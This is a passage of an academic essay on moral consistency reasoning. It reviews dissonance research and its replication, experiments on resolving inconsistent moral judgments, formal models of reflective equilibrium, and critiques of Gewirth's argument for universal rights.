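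The theory predicts that people check others better than they check themselves, in non-moral judgments as well as moral ones. This fits the results of Luptáková and colleagues, who regard their finding as support for the idea that checking moral consistency is a social activity. The theory also predicts that people will judge their own arguments more strictly if they think someone else made them. Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave their arguments, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was really their own. Among those who didn't spot the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. They were evidently able to find flaws that they hadn't looked for when they knew the argument was theirs.

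Other results fit the theory less well. Accountability made no difference in the UK experiments, although people who reason to defend themselves to others might be expected to check their views more carefully when they know they will have to explain them. Mercier and Sperber could answer that people wait for an actual objection before checking. The extra time people spent on others' views also explained only a little of the gap, when it should explain most of it if people are lazy about their own views. Time is a crude measure of effort, so this objection is not decisive.

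Some findings would count more clearly against the theory. People might call others inconsistent just as readily when the others' judgments were consistent. That would mean they were more suspicious of others' judgments than of their own, but no better at checking them. Or people working alone might catch as many of their own inconsistencies as people with critics do, if someone had placed the two cases side by side. Critics would then help only by bringing the cases together, which a diary might do just as well.

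If the theory is right, Anna will probably need someone else to point out her inconsistency. Her assistant is in the best position to notice it, especially if he heard her complain about her manager. But he works for her and may prefer to say nothing, and if he does speak up, she can dismiss his objection as hurt feelings. Singer's nut-taker, by contrast, had to answer to people who could refuse her the nuts. People with power over others may hear fewer objections, and so have fewer chances to discover that they are treating others in ways they would resent.

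## What people do when an inconsistency is pointed out

Suppose the assistant does remind Anna of what she said about her manager, and she can't think of a relevant difference between the two cases. Step 3 of the extension argument holds only if the inconsistency bothers her enough that she wants to resolve it. Much of the research on this question is about cognitive dissonance. People supposedly feel this discomfort when they hold conflicting beliefs or act against a belief, and it supposedly motivates them to change something.

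### The one-dollar lie

The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In the theory's most famous test, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) predicted that people paid to say something they don't believe would come to believe it more if they were paid less.

Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that when a person is paid to say something he doesn't believe, his knowledge of what he thinks conflicts with his knowledge of what he said. The payment is consistent with what he said, because it gives him a reason for saying it. They wrote D for the sum of the conflicts and C for the sum of whatever is consistent, and took the total dissonance to depend on D / (D + C). To illustrate with made-up values, if D is 1 and a bigger payment raises C from 1 to 4, the fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The pressure to change his opinion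 should therefore be greatest when the payment is only just enough to get him to speak.

Male students at Stanford spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next participant, a young woman secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked each student to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from -5 to +5. Students who had not lied gave an average rating of -0.45. The average was -0.05 for those who had lied for twenty dollars and +1.35 for those who had lied for one dollar.

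Each average came from only 20 men. The researchers had also excluded 11 of the original 71, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Some of these men had guessed the purpose of the study, but others had refused the job or told the woman the truth. People who refuse to lie are probably the least likely to come to believe the lie, so excluding them could have made the effect look larger.

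### What survived the replication

Later researchers mostly had participants write an essay instead of telling a lie, and varied whether they were given a choice instead of how much they were paid. Participants write in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some are first told that they are free to refuse, and others are simply told to start. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their views more.

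Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories and 19 countries. They modelled their study on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants that had found an effect of d = 2.40. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and effects in social psychology are usually around 0.3 or 0.4. One group wrote an essay in favour of an unpopular university policy, usually a rise in fees, after a reminder that taking part was voluntary. A second group wrote the same essay without the reminder. A third group got the reminder but wrote about which other policies the university should look into.

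People who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it had no effect on their attitudes. On a nine-point scale, support for the policy averaged 2.60 among those who had freely written in favour of it and 2.66 among those who had just been told to (d = -0.03). Both groups were more favourable than people who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14. The difference between the free writers and those who wrote about something else was small but clear (d = 0.26).

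Defenders of the theory replied that people in the "no choice" group had also felt fairly free, rating their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, so perhaps both groups felt dissonance. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each participant reported feeling. Among people who had argued against their own views, only those who felt free had moved towards what they wrote. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that this is only a correlation. Someone who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free while writing in favour of them and also be less likely to change their mind. They added that nine earlier studies, all counted as support for the theory, had reported even more freedom in their "no choice" groups.

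The older evidence does little to settle this. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 studies that used the essay method with a choice manipulation. These averaged about 17 people per group, and none had registered its plans in advance. A study would need 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, and none of the 104 had that many.

Step 3 depends less on the role of choice than on whether inconsistency is unpleasant and whether that unpleasantness makes people change. The replication supports the first claim. People who had argued against their own views felt more conflicted while writing than those who hadn't, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale (d = 0.58 for those reminded of their choice), and somewhat more uncomfortable. But the replication also provides evidence against the second claim. Among those who had written freely against their own view,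 the ones who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the policy, and accounting for bad feelings didn't help explain the change in attitude. Perhaps the participants persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which doesn't require discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to trace the role of emotion, so the question is still open.

Anna's problem is quite different from the one in these experiments. Two of her own moral judgments conflict with each other, whereas the participants' opinions conflicted with an essay that somebody had asked them to write.

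### Campbell and Kumar's model

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have a theory of moral consistency reasoning, which exposes and resolves different treatment of like cases. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) retells their main example, which comes from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter, collapses half dead at a family's door. The mother pities him, but she knows the Nazis will murder her family if they find him there, and she very reluctantly decides that they must hand him over. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The thought of strangers giving up Marius revolts her. She can find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and the family decides to save Jan.

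Campbell and Kumar describe the mother's two responses as practically inconsistent because she could not act on both if the two cases were the same. Such responses can be feelings or motives as well as beliefs. No general principle comes up in the conversation, which makes the process simpler than reflective equilibrium.

Paulo divides the process into five stages, and illustrates them with a well-known argument that Singer made in 1972.

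1. A person has a quick intuition about each case. She feels that she must rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins her new suit, but feels no duty to give up luxuries to feed a starving child abroad.
2. She notices that the cases are similar and her responses are not. She may suggest a difference, for instance that the second child is far away, and then consult her intuitions about whether distance matters.
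3. If distance in itself doesn't seem to matter, the inconsistency starts to feel unpleasant and she wants to get rid of it.
4. She either revises whichever response seems less tenable or looks for another difference. She might say that plenty of other people could help the starving child, while only she could help the drowning one.
5. If she has found another difference, she tries it on a new case. Singer imagined other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. If she thinks she would still have to rescue the child, that difference fails too, and she goes back to the first stage.

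The third stage of this model is essentially step 3 of the extension argument. Campbell and Kumar give two reasons why people would have such a feeling. We like to think of ourselves as having integrity, and other people don't trust someone whose moral responses are unpredictable. Paulo points out that the second reason depends on who is watching. The mother's neighbours would have regarded Jan as one of their own. If they had seen him as an outsider, treating him worse than Marius might not have troubled anybody. By the same reasoning, Anna's reputation won't suffer if her colleagues think assistants don't count.

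The model is plausible, but Campbell and Kumar give little evidence for it. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* found that they cite only three papers to show that people change their moral opinions in this way, all about the order in which people read trolley problems. In one, by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, judgments of the lever case shifted by about half a point on a seven-point scale when people read the push case first. A wish to treat like cases alike might explain the shift, but psychologists have proposed other explanations. For instance, the first dilemma may draw attention to a causal structure that people then see in the second.

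### Giving people a second chance

A more direct test is to let people judge the same cases again and see whether they become more consistent. *Fallible but improvable* reports such a test, a preregistered online experiment with 1,313 participants that followed two exploratory studies. Each participant rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, so they counted any difference in ratings as an inconsistency. By this strict standard, 62 per cent of the paired responses were inconsistent at first.

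Participants then judged the cases again under one of three conditions. One group saw them on separate screens, as before. A second group saw each pair together on one screen (joint evaluation). The third group also saw the pairs together, but first looked at their earlier answers and said whether they thought those answers were consistent.

| | Separate screens again | Both cases on one screen | One screen, plus consistency question |
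|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs inconsistent at first | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| Of these, fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Of these, at least reduced | 56% | 68% | 66% |
| Of these, unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Of these, made worse | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average inconsistency score, before | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency score, after | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction in each person's score | 23% | 38% | 48% |

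The inconsistency score adds up the gaps between a person's paired ratings and runs from 0 to 25. Over the whole sample, people fully resolved 46 per cent of their inconsistent pairs and at least reduced the gap in 63 per cent, while 30 per cent stayed the same. Seeing the cases side by side lowered scores by 15 percentage points more than seeing them separately a second time, a small effect by the usual standards (d = 0.27).

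Asking people about their consistency had a less certain effect. The average reduction was ten points larger when they were asked, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and they did not resolve a larger share of their inconsistent pairs. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, the question should have made a bigger difference, since it showed them what the researchers were interested in.

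### How much of the change could be chance

Some of these inconsistencies would have disappeared even if nobody cared about consistency. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed that people often change their ratings of a dilemma for no apparent reason. If someone rated two cases 3 and 5 the first time, small random changes could easily make the ratings match.

If everyone answered the second round afresh, with the same 38 per cent chance as before of rating both cases in a pair alike, 38 per cent of the inconsistent pairs would become consistent by luck. The true figure is probably lower, because some pairs are harder to judge alike than others, and the pairs that were inconsistent at first will include more of the hard ones. For example, if half the pairs had a 60 per cent chance of matching and the other half had a 16 per cent chance, the average would still be 38 per cent, but only about 30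 per cent of the inconsistent pairs would become consistent by luck.

People resolved 46 per cent of the inconsistencies, and chance could account for at most about 38 percentage points of that. The group that judged the cases separately both times resolved 38 per cent, which chance alone could just about produce. The two groups that saw the cases together resolved 51 or 52 per cent, which is too high for chance under these assumptions.

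The inconsistency scores are stronger evidence that something besides chance was involved. They include the pairs that were consistent at first, which could only become less consistent. If people's answers were equally erratic in both rounds, random changes would create about as much inconsistency as they removed, and the average score would hardly change. But it fell in all three groups, including the one that never saw the cases together.

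That fall doesn't prove that people wanted to be consistent. The gaps may have narrowed because people understood the cases better on a second reading and answered less erratically. But all three groups had a second reading, so this can't easily explain why the groups that saw the pairs together improved more. The most likely explanation is that many people adjust their answers when they can see they are treating similar cases differently.

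Even with both cases on the screen, people left about a third of their inconsistent pairs as they were or made them worse. Some of them may have seen a moral difference that the researchers had missed, and so had nothing to correct. But participants also left a sizable share of the inconsistencies they had openly admitted unresolved, and those are harder to excuse in this way.

### Whether the change carries over to other beliefs

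Adjusting two ratings on a screen is a small change, but the extension argument holds only if judgments about one case also affect what people think about other things, including general principles.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, found that judging one conflicting case can lead people to revise a moral principle. Most people agree that when lives are at stake, you should save as many as you can by "whatever means necessary", but most also think that a surgeon must not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. In the first experiment, some participants judged the surgeon's case and others didn't, and then everyone rated the principle on a sliding scale. The researchers included unrelated stories and statements to hide their purpose, and asked everyone to come back about six hours later and rate the principle again.

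People who had judged the surgeon's case agreed less with the principle, both straight away (d = 0.79) and six hours later (d = 0.59). A second experiment added groups who rated the principle only after the delay, so nobody had prompted them to think about it when they read the case. The effect still appeared. A randomly chosen person who hadn't read about the surgeon had a 67 per cent chance of agreeing more strongly with the principle than a randomly chosen person who had, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. It seems people can revise a principle without anyone pointing out the conflict.

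These are large effects for such a small intervention, but only about a third of the participants in each experiment came back (67 of 195 in the first). Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between the initial answers of those who returned and those who dropped out, which is reassuring but not conclusive with so few people. Some participants may also have changed how they read the principle without changing what they believed. Before reading about the surgeon, they may not have realised that "whatever means necessary" included killing an innocent patient.

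People's principles also affect which cases they want to treat alike. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, asked 336 people, mostly students at Berkeley, about lying, torture, murder and three other kinds of act. She classed people as consequentialists if they more often let good results justify such acts, and the rest as deontologists, who think some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Participants also judged the lever case, the footbridge case or both. When different people judged each case alone, the average ratings were 2.03 points apart on a six-point scale of permissibility. When the same people judged both, the gap was 1.57 points.

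Only the consequentialists accounted for this narrowing. The deontologists gave much the same ratings whether they saw one case or two. The effect was small (r = 0.13), and most consequentialists still rated the two cases differently. But the pattern makes sense, because approving of one death that saves five and condemning another is awkward if you think only results matter, but not if you think it also matters how someone dies. The deontologists may have cared just as much about consistency but had less to fix, so researchers can't measure how much people dislike inconsistency just by counting how many change their answers.

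Seeing two cases together does not always push people in the same direction, either. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, also presented the lever and footbridge cases together. Most people who see them separately would pull the lever but not push the man. When participants considered both at once, a different view emerged, that one should not act in either case and should let the five people die. When later studies by Barak-Corren and colleagues required participants to choose between two harmful acts, participants preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more repugnant. The researchers suggest that joint evaluation could polarise moral judgment.

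In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested a technique closer to what Marius did to his mother. Participants first thought about a dilemma from behind a veil of ignorance, which Rawls made famous, asking themselves what they would want if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be. Then they faced the ordinary version of the same dilemma. Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, those who had done the exercise were more likely to choose whatever did the most good overall, including in a real decision about which of two charities should get a donation. People seem to carry an impartial judgment over into a case where nobody has asked them to be impartial. However, the second question came soon after the first and concerned the same dilemma, while Anna would have to connect two separate episodes.

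All of these experiments except the one about charities used situations that few participants would ever face. Beliefs that support a person's habits may be much harder to change. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a strong conviction, especially one she has expressed in public, may deny that it applies to the case that exposes the inconsistency. People who eat meat have many opportunities to do this. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, describes Paul, who eats meat against his own values. He can ease his discomfort by persuading himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals, and go on eating it.

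Some evidence suggests that principles can also change feelings slowly. Lombrozo cites a 1997 study by Paul Rozin and colleagues, which found that people who give up meat for moral reasons can gradually come to find it disgusting. If people's intuitions adapt to their principles over months or years, experiments that last an hour or a day will miss much of the effect. But these people had already acted on their principles by giving up meat, so the finding doesn't show how many meat-eaters would be persuaded to stop.

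### Differences between people and cultures

People varied widely around the average. In *Fallible but improvable*, people who saw the paired cases together reduced their inconsistency scores by 38 per cent on average, but the standard deviation was 58.5 percentage points. Nobody could reduce a score by more than 100 per cent, so a spread that wide means some people became considerably less consistent. Part of the variation must be noise, since each score was based on only five pairs.

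Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom argued in 1995 that some people care about consistency more than others do. They developed the Preference for Consistency scale, a questionnaire that measures how far people agree with statements such as that it is important for their actions to match their beliefs. In their experiments, high scorers tended to behave as theories of consistency predict, while low scorers did not. Bator and Cialdini followed this up in 2006 with two essay experiments, in which they distinguished a motive for consistency from "aconsistency" and "anticonsistency". According to a list compiled by Sleegers and colleagues, one of these experiments had about 31 people per group and the other about 11. People very plausibly differ in this way, but we can't estimate by how much from small studies using a method that later failed a large replication.

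Responses to inconsistency may also differ between cultures. In 1999, Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett showed Chinese and American students pairs of seemingly contradictory research findings. The American students tended to side more firmly with the finding they thought more plausible, while the Chinese students tended to give both some credit. Peng and Nisbett linked this difference to a Chinese tradition of dialectical thinking, which accepts that opposing claims may each contain some truth.

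Research on dissonance has produced a similar contrast. Some experiments ask people to choose between two things they like about equally, then test whether they rate the chosen one more highly afterward. As Vaidis and colleagues note, people who define themselves mainly through their relationships with others seem to do this less than people who think of themselves as independent. But *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a new analysis of the 2024 replication data, notes that many researchers doubt whether this method is valid. The new analysis will look for cultural differences among 3,822 participants in 18 countries. The replication found no statistically significant variation between laboratories (p = 0.07), but nearly all the participants were university students, and students from different countries may resemble each other more than the countries'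 general populations do.

None of this shows that people in some cultures are more comfortable with double standards. Peng and Nisbett's students were weighing claims about the world, and it is often sensible to give both sides some credit when the evidence conflicts. Someone who readily accepts that both sides in a quarrel have a point could still resent a manager for ignoring a rule he holds her to.

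## Why consistency does not settle which belief should change

Suppose the conflict does bother Anna and she wants to resolve it. According to step 4 of the extension argument, she will do so by extending the norm to her assistant. But she could also make her views consistent in ways that don't benefit him.

### Three ways out of a conflict

Anna can keep her principle that nobody should overrule a colleague without hearing them first, apply it to her assistant, and change her judgment of how she treated him. She can drop the principle, but then she loses the basis for her complaint about her manager. Or she can find a difference between the two cases, perhaps that the assistant started only last month, and limit the principle to experienced staff.

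Any of these would make her consistent, but logic alone doesn't determine which she should choose. The philosopher Gilbert Harman held more generally that formal logic is not a theory of reasoning.

When a person's judgment conflicts with her principle, her response will depend on how hard each option is for her. Suppose the easiest is to find a difference between the cases, because excuses come easily. Revising her judgment is harder, since she would have to admit a fault. Dropping the principle is hardest, but only because her own complaint rests on it. She will then look for a difference and find one.

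Now suppose her colleagues challenge the excuse by reminding her that she expected a hearing in her own first month. The difficulty of defending a difference rises to 6, so revising her judgment becomes the easiest option. But if hearing the assistant out would take up hours of her week, self-interest might add 3 to the difficulty of that revision, and then she drops the principle.

| | Find a difference | Revise her judgment | Drop the principle | What she does |
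|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 4 | 5 | Finds a difference |
| Critics attack her excuse | 6 | 4 | 5 | Revises her judgment |
| Self-interest matters too | 6 | 7 | 5 | Drops the principle |

The norm spreads to the assistant only when her judgment about him is the easiest thing to give up. Caring more about the principle would not be enough. If dropping it were rated 9 for difficulty in the last row, she would go back to her excuse, which is rated 6. With self-interest in play, both other options would have to be rated above 7.

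A stronger dislike of inconsistency wouldn't be enough either. It would make Anna more likely to do something about the conflict, but it wouldn't make any of the three solutions easier to accept than the others.

Philosophers have no settled rule for choosing between a principle and a judgment about a case. Paulo reports that some speak of the "primacy" of cases, meaning that an intuition about a concrete case almost always overrides a conflicting intuition about a principle. Horne and colleagues' participants did something similar when, after reading about the surgeon, they agreed less with saving lives by any means necessary. If Anna did the same, she would keep her view that she treated the assistant properly and weaken her principle.

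Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, describe someone who thinks we should maximise average well-being and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. She could overrule her intuition that eugenics is wrong, change the principle, or decide the case is too different from those the principle covers. She could also postpone the question and remain inconsistent, with no immediate downside.

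### Support that runs in both directions

In Anna's example, the drawbacks of giving up each belief stay fixed while she decides, but in real cases they probably change, because what people want to conclude, or already half believe, affects how strong the arguments seem to them.

In coherence-based reasoning, support runs from premises to a conclusion and also from the conclusion back to the premises. Psychologists model this as constraint satisfaction in a network. Each belief has a level of activation, which represents how strongly the person accepts it. Beliefs that fit together raise each other's activation, and beliefs that conflict lower each other's. The levels adjust until they settle, usually with one set of compatible beliefs strong and its rivals weak, even if the two sides started out almost equal.

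In a 1999 study, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon gave participants an invented lawsuit in which a software company sued an investor who had posted a damaging message about it on an internet bulletin board. Participants rated the points at issue, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system, before they read about the lawsuit and again after they gave a verdict. Their first ratings did little to predict which side they would favour, but their later ratings had shifted to support their verdicts.

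The bulletin board question is about which cases are relevantly alike, and people's answers to it shifted along with their other judgments. If Anna is confident that she did nothing wrong, her confidence may make the assistant's inexperience seem more important than it did an hour earlier. That would make it easier for her to find a difference between the cases just when she needs one. Something similar may have happened to the philosophers whose verdicts on trolley cases affected which principles they later endorsed.

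Holyoak and Derek Powell argued in 2016 that people make everyday moral judgments by fitting rights, duties and consequences together instead of deducing verdicts from a single rule. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read use coherence-based reasoning to explain many biases that psychologists had mostly studied separately.

Letting a conclusion affect its premises is not irrational in itself. It is part of the method of reflective equilibrium, and Harman thought there was evidence that people reason towards such an equilibrium by constraint satisfaction. But Rawls wanted people to start from judgments they had made calmly and with nothing to gain. Anna's wish to be blameless can enter the network and strengthen a convenient belief, just as evidence can.

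### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Even an ideal reasoner with no such wishes would have to decide what to give up. The formal model by Beisbart and colleagues shows how much depends on that decision. An agent in the model has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good her position is:

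- Account measures how well the theory fits her commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and falls less if the theory implies something she hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- Faithfulness falls when she abandons commitments she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The overall score is

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

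where the three weights add up to 1. The agent picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops and never lowers the score.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five. The agent starts out accepting three verdicts. One is that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, and the other two are the usual verdicts on the trolley cases, that it is permissible to pull the lever to divert the trolley but not to push the man off the footbridge. The fourth sentence is the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies the verdicts on the judge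 and the footbridge but contradicts the verdict on the lever.

Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is how far the position falls short on that measure. If the agent adopts the principle and reverses her verdict on diverting the trolley, she changes her mind on one of four sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94. If she rejects the principle and treats the three verdicts as separate principles, systematicity falls to 0.75. She could also accept the principle and keep the verdict it contradicts, which lowers the account score to 0.94. The table gives the total scores for three sets of weights, listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. Freivogel used the first set, and the other two are further illustrations.

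| Final position | Weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Weights 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | Weights 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the principle, reverses the trolley verdict | 0.994 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Rejects the principle, keeps all three verdicts | 0.913 | 0.988 | 0.875 |
| Accepts the principle, keeps the trolley verdict | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.988 |

With Freivogel's weights, the agent extends the principle to a case she had judged differently, as step 4 requires. An agent who cares much more about keeping her original views gives up the principle instead. With the third set of weights, the contradictory position scores highest. Beisbart and colleagues also require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other, so they would not call this position a reflective equilibrium. But it shows that someone who values consistency among other things may prefer to accept a contradiction.

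Beisbart and colleagues don't settle what the weights should be. The weights might be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to each person. If they are up to each person, two people could reason flawlessly from the same beliefs and still disagree about which to give up.

Fixing the weights doesn't always produce a single answer either. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, an agent accepts five sentences that are consistent but don't follow from any one principle. Two rival principles each imply three of the five and contradict one of the others. Both lead to equally good final positions, and a random choice decides between them.

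To measure how often this happens, Freivogel ran the model from 26,000 starting positions on randomly generated topics. In 13,621 of them, the agent could reach at least one full equilibrium, in which her theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else. Of these starting positions, 77 per cent led to only one such equilibrium. When two agents started from different positions on the same topic and each had a single full equilibrium, they reached the same one in only 27 per cent of the 2,444 pairs.

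Reasoning brought the agents closer together. Only 7 per cent of the paired starting positions were compatible, compared with 31 per cent of the final ones. In another set of simulations, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only about 22 different equilibria. The search for a consistent and simple theory therefore ruled out most views. Yet for every sentence on every topic, some equilibrium included the sentence and another included its denial. The method alone would therefore not guarantee that an agent accepted a sentence such as "other people's liberty deserves respect".

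Baumgaertner and Lassiter found even less agreement with a different model, in which ten agents meet cases one at a time. Nearly all the agents who began with different principles still disagreed at the end. Agents often diverged even when they began with the same principle and intuitions, because one might change her principle while another kept hers and overruled an intuition, and each choice limited the later ones. They tended to agree only under conditions that Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider unrealistic, such as meeting the same cases in the same order and handling conflicts in the same way.

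These agents never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real people agree more because they do. Judges, for example, have to follow earlier decisions. But the models probably understate one source of disagreement. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, all the sentences and the logical relations between them are fixed from the start, so an agent can't think of a new exception halfway through. Anna can, and in her example adding an exception was the easiest change to make.

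### Whether valuing one's own freedom commits one to everyone's

Consistency would force Anna to extend the norm if she could neither drop it nor find a relevant difference. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent is in this position with respect to freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument roughly as follows, from the agent's own point of view:

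1. I act for purposes that I consider good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
5. I have a right to them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so all agents have it.

If Gewirth's argument works, an agent who starts with no concern for anyone else must respect other people's freedom or contradict herself. Gewirth called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the rights of the people their actions affect as well as their own.

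Few people would dispute the first premise, although someone acting on a compulsion might. "Good" here means only worth achieving by the agent's own standards, so a burglar who wants to steal a television considers his purpose good.

The second premise is also plausible for some kinds of freedom. Gewirth defined freedom as control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice, and well-being includes life, health and food, among other things. Anna could hardly pursue anything if other people constantly coerced or deceived her. But she can pursue many purposes in a job where her manager overrules her plans. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it may protect her assistant from violence and coercion without giving him a say over his schedule.

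The third premise, "I must have freedom", is ambiguous. It could mean that Anna can't get what she wants without freedom, or that the world ought to provide her with it. The second premise supports only the first meaning, but the fourth premise seems to need the second meaning.

Many critics think the argument fails at this step. Bernard Williams, for instance, questioned in 1985 whether an agent who needs freedom has to claim a right to it. A burglar needs the police to stay away, but he needn't think they ought to. He can hope they don't come, and run if they do. In the same way, an agent could fight for her freedom without believing anyone who took it would be doing wrong.

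Gewirth replied that an agent who denies having the right must consider it acceptable for others to leave her without freedom, which contradicts her view that she must have freedom. This reply seems to confuse two meanings of "acceptable", being content with something and thinking it isn't wrong. The burglar isn't content to be arrested, but he may still think the police do nothing wrong by arresting him, or he may have no view about right and wrong at all.

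A second problem appears in the sixth premise. Gewirth described the right in the fifth premise as prudential, meaning that the agent claims it to protect her own interests. If her interests give her a reason to want others to leave her alone, then by the same logic their interests give them a reason to want her to leave them alone. She can agree to that without having any reason of her own to leave them alone, just as a chess player who needs to protect her king can know that her opponent needs to protect his and still attack it. "I need my freedom" generalises to "you need yours", but this does not establish "I ought to respect yours".

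Gewirth answered that the agent bases her claim entirely on being an agent. If she tried to limit the right to people with some special quality, such as talent, she would have to say that she would have no right to freedom if she lacked it. But without talent she would still be an agent with purposes, so she would still have to claim the right. This is a good reply to anyone who claims a right for herself and looks for a reason to deny it to others, because it blocks the third way out of the conflict. It has much less force against someone who never claimed a right.

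An argument from consistency is more persuasive if the agent already has some moral beliefs. Someone who accepts that human beings have equal rights can hardly claim freedom for herself as a human right and deny it to others. The extension argument starts from a general norm of fairness, so it has an advantage over Gewirth's, which tries to do without any moral premise. But the agent must not drop or narrow the norm when it becomes inconvenient, and consistency alone doesn't ensure that.

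R. M. Hare's theory of universalizability requires less. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about any case that is exactly alike in its general features, whoever occupies each role. He imagined a man who could have his debtor imprisoned but who also owes money to someone who could do the same to him. If the man says he ought to imprison his debtor, he has to accept that his creditor ought to imprison him, provided the cases are relevantly alike.

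Anna is in much the same position between her manager and her assistant. Like Sidgwick's axiom, Hare's test rules out the excuse that she is Anna and her assistant isn't. She could still refuse to make a moral judgment about either case, or sincerely accept that her manager should be free to overrule her. Hare recognised both possibilities and admitted that a fanatic might accept even being treated terribly for the sake of an ideal.

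### What the computer-checked proofs assume

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The conclusion follows from the premises they used. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they say they also found and fixed some minor problems, and that they did not set out to defend Gewirth's theory against its rivals.

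Fuenmayor and Benzmüller took two of their premises directly from Gewirth: agents consider their purposes good, and they also consider whatever they need for a good purpose good. They had to add other premises of their own. One makes being an agent an essential property of any agent, which implies that whoever counts as an agent from her own point of view also counts as one from everyone else's.

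Another added premise says that if something is possible, and an agent must consider it good simply because it is an agent, then it is obligatory, in the sense that it ought to come about. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this the weakest premise they could find that would make the proof work, and they describe the obligation as instrumental, a matter of pursuing what one considers good.

But critics reject the step this premise takes, from what an agent can't help valuing to what ought to happen, for every agent. The formula doesn't specify whose purposes the "ought" serves, so it doesn't distinguish "my freedom ought to be secure, given what I want" from "everyone ought to respect my freedom". A critic can accept every inference in the proof and reject this premise without contradicting herself. The proof is still useful because it narrows the dispute to a few explicit assumptions.

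The dispute has some practical importance, because *Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes using Gewirth's principle to constrain artificial general intelligence. If the argument is sound, any machine that acts on purposes and reasons well would have to respect human freedom, whatever its other goals. If the critics are right, a machine could reason perfectly and value its own freedom without having to conclude that it should respect ours.

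## How people choose principles to suit their conclusions

Logic allows Anna to limit her principle to experienced staff, so step 4 depends partly on whether people choose principles because they find them convincing or because they like the conclusions the principles support.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished people who just want the right answer from people who want a particular answer. The first group use the reasoning methods they consider most appropriate, while the second use the ones most likely to produce the answer they want. Psychologists now usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for the second case.

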